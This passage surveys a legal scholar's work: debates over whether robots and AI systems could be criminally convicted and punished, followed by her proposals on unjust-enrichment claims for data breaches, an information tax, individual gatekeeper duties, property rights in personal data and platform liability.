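Simmler and Markwalder reach a conclusion close to Hu's, but their reasoning could lead to different robots being held guilty. Hu looks at what a robot's algorithms can do, while Simmler and Markwalder look at how people regard the robot. They expect humanoid machines such as Pepper, a companion robot that displays emotions, to dominate the debate. Under their approach, a likeable humanoid might be a better candidate for guilt than a faceless program that is better able to make moral decisions. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, replies that nobody can disprove a prediction about the future, but that people today seem unlikely to hold robots to moral expectations. He adds that "criminal sanctions" would be an old-fashioned name for whatever such a system imposed, because the term depends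 on human ideas such as blame and retribution.

### Punishing a machine

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed five features of punishment. It involves pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant, it is for an offence against legal rules, and it falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence. People other than the offender impose it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system whose rules the offender broke. A court could easily meet most of these conditions with a robot, but the unpleasantness is a difficulty. If a robot feels nothing and wants nothing, no consequence is unpleasant for it, so nobody can punish it.

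Hart's word "normally" makes Hu's position easier to defend. A homeless man who is glad of a warm cell is still being punished, because people normally dislike prison. By the same reasoning, shutting a robot down might count as punishment whether or not the robot minds. Hu would choose whatever measures reduce reoffending. Abbott and Sarch mention censure, deactivation and reprogramming as penalties that could target an AI directly. In Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, Markwalder suggests restricting a robot's computing capacity or scrapping it, though she says this is still science fiction.

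Reprogramming would probably prevent the most harm, but it looks the least like punishment. A mechanic who repairs faulty brakes has not punished the car. Hu can reply that reprogramming a convicted robot is different because a court has first declared that the robot did wrong. Her theory then depends much more on the verdict than on what happens to the robot afterwards.

Weigend argues that retribution requires offenders to feel punished in some way and to connect the punishment with the wrong, a requirement he and his co-authors had already set out in 2016. A company can do much of this through its managers, who can respond to deterrence, compensate victims and improve how the business runs. He wrote in 2024 that today's robots can do none of it, though "their grandchildren" might be sensitive to moral blame. Bhargava and Velasquez make a similar point about a self-driving car that kills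 someone. They say that infecting the car with a virus as punishment would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

Part of Weigend's requirement is easier to meet in 2026 than it was in 2024. A current AI model can read a record of what it did, read the judgment against it, and explain how the two are connected. But it may not remember the events, and there is no accepted way to find out whether it would feel the penalty. Future machines may be more responsive. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that military robots useful enough to fight on their own would need to respond to blame, and that a robot able to do so might be a fit subject for punishment.

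Punishing a robot might still change how people behave. Abbott and Sarch argue that developers, owners and users would take more care if a court could destroy a profitable system. Bhargava and Velasquez disagree, arguing that an AI system has no human members to deter and that punishing it would do little to improve an engineer's conduct. Abbott and Sarch have the stronger argument, because owners can lose money on a machine without being part of it. But a regulator that could confiscate dangerous machines could give owners the same incentive without having to prove any machine guilty.

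Weigend cites survey research in which a fairly large share of people supported punishing robots, although many of them realised that it would not achieve the usual purposes of punishment. This gives some support to Hu's view that convictions would give victims relief. Abbott and Sarch accept that such relief is a benefit, and that the law might lose legitimacy if it ignored widespread blame. But they warn that punishing machines to satisfy a desire for retaliation would resemble giving in to a mob, and that public support does not make a practice just.

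### Whether other remedies would do better

Bhargava and Velasquez doubt that a case without a guilty human needs a remedy. In their view, people sometimes die without anyone being to blame, and a terrible event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear. If they are right, the absence of a culpable programmer gives a court no reason to convict the robot. Hu would have to show that the robot itself is guilty, and she could not use the responsibility gap to make up for weaknesses in her replies to the four objections.

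The law has two established ways to convict a defendant without finding that the defendant itself had a guilty mind, and Abbott and Sarch apply both to AI. One is to attribute a developer's guilty mind to the system, as courts attribute an employee's to a company. This works only if a developer had a guilty mind, and prosecutors can usually charge that developer.

Legislators could instead create strict liability offences for AI. Even these normally require a voluntary act, which lawyers tend to understand as movement under conscious guidance. A statute could avoid this requirement by giving AI systems a duty to prevent certain harms and making it an offence to breach that duty. But if courts convicted machines without finding fault, a conviction would no longer show much about wrongdoing, and so would lose the censure that is Hu's main reason for wanting it.

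Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI, but the drawbacks are too great. Punishment could harm innocent people who own or rely on the system. It could also suggest that AI systems are actors on a par with humans, and so encourage claims that they have rights, which might restrict valuable human activities. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, and believe these would have substantially the same benefits. Hu's best answer is that an award of damages does not condemn anyone. The disagreement is then about the value of publicly condemning a machine, which neither side has measured.

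Weigend would rather hold companies criminally responsible for robots that they control and that operate for their benefit. Under Austrian law, a company is liable if a manager commits an offence on its behalf or in breach of its duties. It is also liable if an employee unlawfully commits an offence that management could have prevented, or made much harder, by taking proper care. Weigend argues that the law could in principle extend this kind of corporate responsibility to cover the acts of robots as well as those of employees.

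He admits that corporate criminal liability is based more on the practical aim of preventing crime than on consistent theory. It has a clear advantage over Hu's proposal because a company has money to pay and managers who can change how it operates. But it does not help when no company is responsible for a harmful program, a case that Abbott and Sarch also found difficult.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents for high-stakes uses, such as government work, to refuse illegal orders. The law would place duties directly on the agents, including core parts of existing criminal and constitutional law. O'Keefe and his co-authors want agents to obey much of the law that already binds people before any harm occurs, whereas Hu would write a separate code for robots and try them after they had done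 harm. Their proposal does not depend on whether an agent understands right and wrong or can suffer punishment, as long as its developers can make it comply.

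## Her work on personal data, unjust enrichment and online platforms

Hu argues for convicting robots partly because there may be no human at fault, but her work on personal data usually involves someone who is, often a company that failed to protect its customers' records. The customers still tend to lose in court because they cannot prove that the failure cost them anything. Hu suggests that they instead claim what the company gained.

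### Recovering a gain

Suppose a bank customer mistypes an account number and sends $500 to a stranger. The stranger has done nothing wrong but must normally return the money under the law of unjust enrichment, a branch of private law. A claimant must usually prove that the defendant received a benefit at the claimant's expense and that it would be unjust for the defendant to keep it. The remedy, called restitution, makes the defendant give up the gain, whereas damages normally depend on what the claimant lost.

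People whose data has been stolen often cannot show a loss. Hu (2023), in *Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution in Data Security Law*, describes how American courts have dismissed their claims because the company holding the data owed them no duty to protect it, or because they could not trace a later fraud to a particular theft. Federal courts also require a concrete injury before they will hear a case, a rule known as standing. Some appeal courts are reluctant to find such an injury if nobody has yet misused the stolen data.

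Some customers have therefore argued that they overpaid. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), thieves took two unsecured laptops holding data on about 1.2 million customers of a health insurer. The customers said that part of their premiums went towards data security, which the insurer did not provide properly, and a federal appeal court let their claim proceed. In *Kuhns v. Scottrade* (2017), hackers had stolen the data of more than 4.6 million customers of a stockbroker. Another appeal court rejected a similar claim, partly because the customers had not alleged that any specific portion of their fees went towards protecting data.

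Hu thinks both courts used the wrong test. An insurer may use premiums to pay its staff, but customers cannot demand a refund if the staff go unpaid, so how AvMed spent the money does not show what its customers were buying. The *Kuhns* test is too strict, because companies seldom price security separately. She would have courts presume that customers paid for security if it was reasonable to expect the company to protect their data, they gave it money or data of economic value, and it was reasonable to expect part of that payment to go toward protection. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence of how it sets its prices.

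One of her examples is a company that promises to spend 5% of customers' payments on data security but spends only 2%. An insurer with a million customers who each pay $1,000 a year would then spend $20 per customer instead of $50, and would owe each of them $30, or $30 million in all. If thieves then copied the records and used 200 of them for fraud, a claim for damages would help at most the 200 customers affected, and each would have to link the fraud to this theft. All million customers could claim restitution, because they all paid for protection they did not get. If the insurer had made no promise about spending, the court would work out a reasonable price for security from the cost of adequate measures and the price of the policy.

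### Why the claim suits large groups

Few people would sue over $30, so these claims depend on class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. American courts allow a class action for money only if the questions common to the group outweigh those particular to each member. Losses from a data breach vary greatly, and Hu shows why using an average does not solve the problem. In her example, 100 of 500 surveyed victims lost $100 each, ten lost $1,000 each and the rest lost nothing, for an average loss of $40. Paying everyone $40 would compensate most victims for losses they never had and leave the ten worst affected $960 short each.

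Courts can instead settle the company's liability first and let individuals prove their losses later, but few people bother. After a breach at the payment company Heartland, an estimated 130 million people might have claimed from a $1 million settlement fund, but only 290 received anything, and they received $1,925 in total. An overpayment claim avoids this difficulty because the company's records show who paid and on what terms.

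Strahilevitz (2020), in *Data Security's Unjust Enrichment Theory*, argued that a well-known court opinion on data breaches had missed an opportunity to solve a problem with such suits in federal courts. Hu agrees with him that overpayment should satisfy the standing rule, since losing money is a concrete injury. Her main addition to earlier work is to set out in detail what follows for class actions. Standing became a more pressing question after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. In an essay excerpted in Public Citizen's *Chao paper suggests unjust enrichment claims confer standing, even after TransUnion*, the law professor Bernard Chao warns that the decision may have stopped Congress from enforcing new privacy rights through fixed statutory damages. He too proposes unjust enrichment as a way around it.

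Courts have also accepted the theory that customers would not have shopped with a company had they known about its poor security. Customers of the retailer Target used this theory after hackers stole the data of about 110 million people. Hu argues that the company's gain is either the part of the price meant for security, which makes this another overpayment claim, or whatever the company earned by using the customers' data. The theory is less suited to class actions because each customer may have to prove that they would have shopped elsewhere.

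A third route is to claim the money a company saved by knowingly neglecting security, for example by leaving sensitive files unencrypted. This is difficult because a court would have to estimate what the company should have spent, subtract what it did spend, and divide the difference among the victims. A company that spent heavily on useless software would have saved nothing, although its customers could still say they had not received what they paid for.

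### Objections to the overpayment claim

If each of several million customers recovers even one dollar, the total exceeds many past privacy settlements, and a single breach could ruin a company whose customers had suffered little harm. Hu replies that a breach does not by itself prove poor security, and a company that met its industry's standards would owe nothing. Liability also cannot exceed what customers paid, so a company can plan for it. This is a good answer to the worry about unpredictable awards, but it does less to show that the sum would be proportionate to the harm. On proportionality, the claim has to rest on the simpler point that the company took money for something it did not deliver.

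Contract law is a more serious obstacle, because American courts generally refuse an unjust enrichment claim where a valid contract covers the same subject. This was another reason the customers lost in *Kuhns*. Hu would allow the claim if it did not disturb how the contract divided the risks, for instance where the contract promised security but set no remedy for failing to provide it. The choice of claim can affect the amount recovered. If customers paid $10 for security with a market value of $8 and received none, they would recover the full $10 in restitution but perhaps only $8 in contract damages.

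A company can also exclude the claim in its terms. Sony defeated one such claim because its privacy policy said it could not guarantee the security of customers' information. Hu answers that state law may limit such clauses and that some companies would rather compete on security. But she accepts that customers are unlikely to read the clauses, and customers who don't read them cannot reward a company for leaving them out. Her proposal would therefore be much stronger with a legal limit on these disclaimers.

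Hu returned to this branch of law in *Unjust Enrichment and AI*, a chapter in a 2024 Cambridge handbook on private law and AI. One current dispute in that field is over training data. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, point out that developers need enormous amounts of human-made work, whose creators have neither consented nor been paid, and that lawyers mostly treat this as a copyright question. In an unjust enrichment claim, the creators would seek part of the developer's gain. They would face a difficulty that AvMed's customers did not, because some American courts also require the claimant to have lost something, and a novelist whose book a developer copied has paid the developer nothing.

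### Taxing the use of information

A customer's claim against a careless company does not help people who never dealt with that company. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, explains how one person's data can expose another. If analysis of many workers' data suggests that users of Firefox or Chrome perform better, an employer may think less of an applicant who uses Internet Explorer. The applicant is worse off because of data that strangers disclosed, though no single stranger's data made much difference.

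In *The Case for an Information Tax* (2019), Hu had already proposed taxing certain data controllers, the organisations that decide how personal data is used, to compensate victims of data misuse. A victim would not need to work out which company caused the harm. The article concerns cumulative harm, which builds up when many people or companies misuse information, even if each contributes little.

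Ben Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2018) had compared these wider harms to pollution and argued that torts, contracts and disclosure rules deal with them badly. Hu describes his proposal as a tax on the individuals who supply the data, meant to make them take account of the harm to others. Her own tax falls on organisations and is meant to raise money for compensation. An obvious objection is that a careful company may pay as much as a careless one, so neither has a reason to improve. By 2021 Hu was presenting the tax as one way to fund a compensation scheme and relying on legal duties to change behaviour.

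### Individuals as gatekeepers

One of those duties would fall on ordinary people. Lawyers call someone a gatekeeper if they can stop another person's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Hu extends the idea to anyone who holds personal data, including data about friends. She argues that a gatekeeper duty is most useful when the misuse is deliberate or reckless and the likely harm is serious. Suing fraudsters and stalkers can achieve little because they may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, but they often need somebody to give them the data.

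Under her proposal, people would have to take reasonable steps to prevent the misuse of data if they knew facts indicating that a recipient was "highly likely" to misuse it or help others do so. Recipients who help others include companies that routinely pass data on without good grounds to trust the buyers. An organisation would be treated as such a company unless it declared that it did not pass data on, or that it had good grounds to trust the buyers. Someone who read a quiz app's admission that it sold data without checking the buyers, and gave it access to friends' messages anyway, could be liable. Public authorities could fine people who broke the duty and put the money towards compensation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already does something similar, and paid $14.46 billion into 243 funds for defrauded investors between 2002 and 2013.

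The main objection is that most people cannot tell who will misuse their data. Hu therefore limits the duty to people who know the warning signs, lets them rely on companies' declarations, and exempts disclosures needed for essential services they cannot reasonably replace. She accepts that some companies would lie, but says regulators could then act against them for deception. That would help against an established business but do little against a fraudster abroad, because regulators would find it just as hard to act against him for lying as for misusing the data.

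If one person refuses to provide data, a wrongdoer can also ask someone else. Hu replies that if many people refuse, their combined refusals could still keep a dataset too small to be useful. Her proposal to convict robots relies on a similar hope, that owners and trainers would watch one another.

She also argues for a social duty to secure data, enforced by public opinion, and supports it with a model. Suppose a data breach would cost Ann *L*. There is a probability *p* that hackers get her data from her, unless she prevents this by spending *c* on security, and a probability *q* that they get it from somebody else who holds it. Her expected cost is *c* + *qL* if she buys security and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* if she doesn't. Buying it is worthwhile only if *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*).

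In Hu's example, *L* is 100, *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 28. If the only other holder is careful, *q* is zero, and Ann should buy security because 28 is less than 30. If that holder is careless and *q* is 0.2, the most she should spend falls to 24, so she should not buy it. With ten careless holders, it falls to about 3. This may help explain why people who say they value privacy do so little to protect it. It also implies that frightening stories about data breaches could make people less careful, by convincing them that their data will leak anyway.

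The result depends on the assumption that a second leak of the same data does no further harm. That may be true of an embarrassing secret, which can only come out once, but it is less likely to be true of bank details, which two separate gangs could use. If every leak added its own loss, Ann would compare *c* with *pL* alone, and other people's carelessness would not affect her decision.

### Property rights in personal data

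*Private and Common Property Rights in Personal Data* (2021) examines ownership of personal data. A private owner can generally exclude other people, while the members of a group share common property. Private ownership suits personal data poorly when the data concerns several people. A group photo relates to everyone in it, so letting each person sell it freely would leave the others unprotected, but giving each person a veto might mean it is never used. Hu was still speaking on property rights in data at Bristol in May 2025, according to her CV at the National University of Singapore.

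Owners might also sell their data too cheaply. Hu cites a survey of 15,600 people in six countries, who would share their location for an average of $1.82 a month and their bank balance for $8.44. At those prices, a right to sell data would do little to protect the other people whom the data exposes. Common ownership could let a group refuse to sell collectively, but somebody would have to decide who belonged to the group and who could speak for it.

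### Online platforms and Singapore criminal law

Hu's chapter *Platform Liability for Terrorist Activities* (2022) deals with companies whose services terrorists use. In her gatekeeper article, Hu says platforms in general can spot patterns of misconduct across many users and can usually afford to act, but fear of liability may lead them to delete lawful posts. They may also be unable to read encrypted messages that an individual user can see. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, unless the platform helped create what made the content unlawful. Hu would divide responsibility between platforms and users, and says the duty on individuals does not remove the need for duties on large technology companies.

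She and four co-authors also wrote the chapter on criminal law and procedure in *Law and Technology in Singapore* (2021), and a new version appeared in 2025. The National University of Singapore also lists her articles on compensation for investors in Hong Kong and on a defence to restitution claims in tax cases, in addition to her early work on crowdfunding and Chinese food safety.
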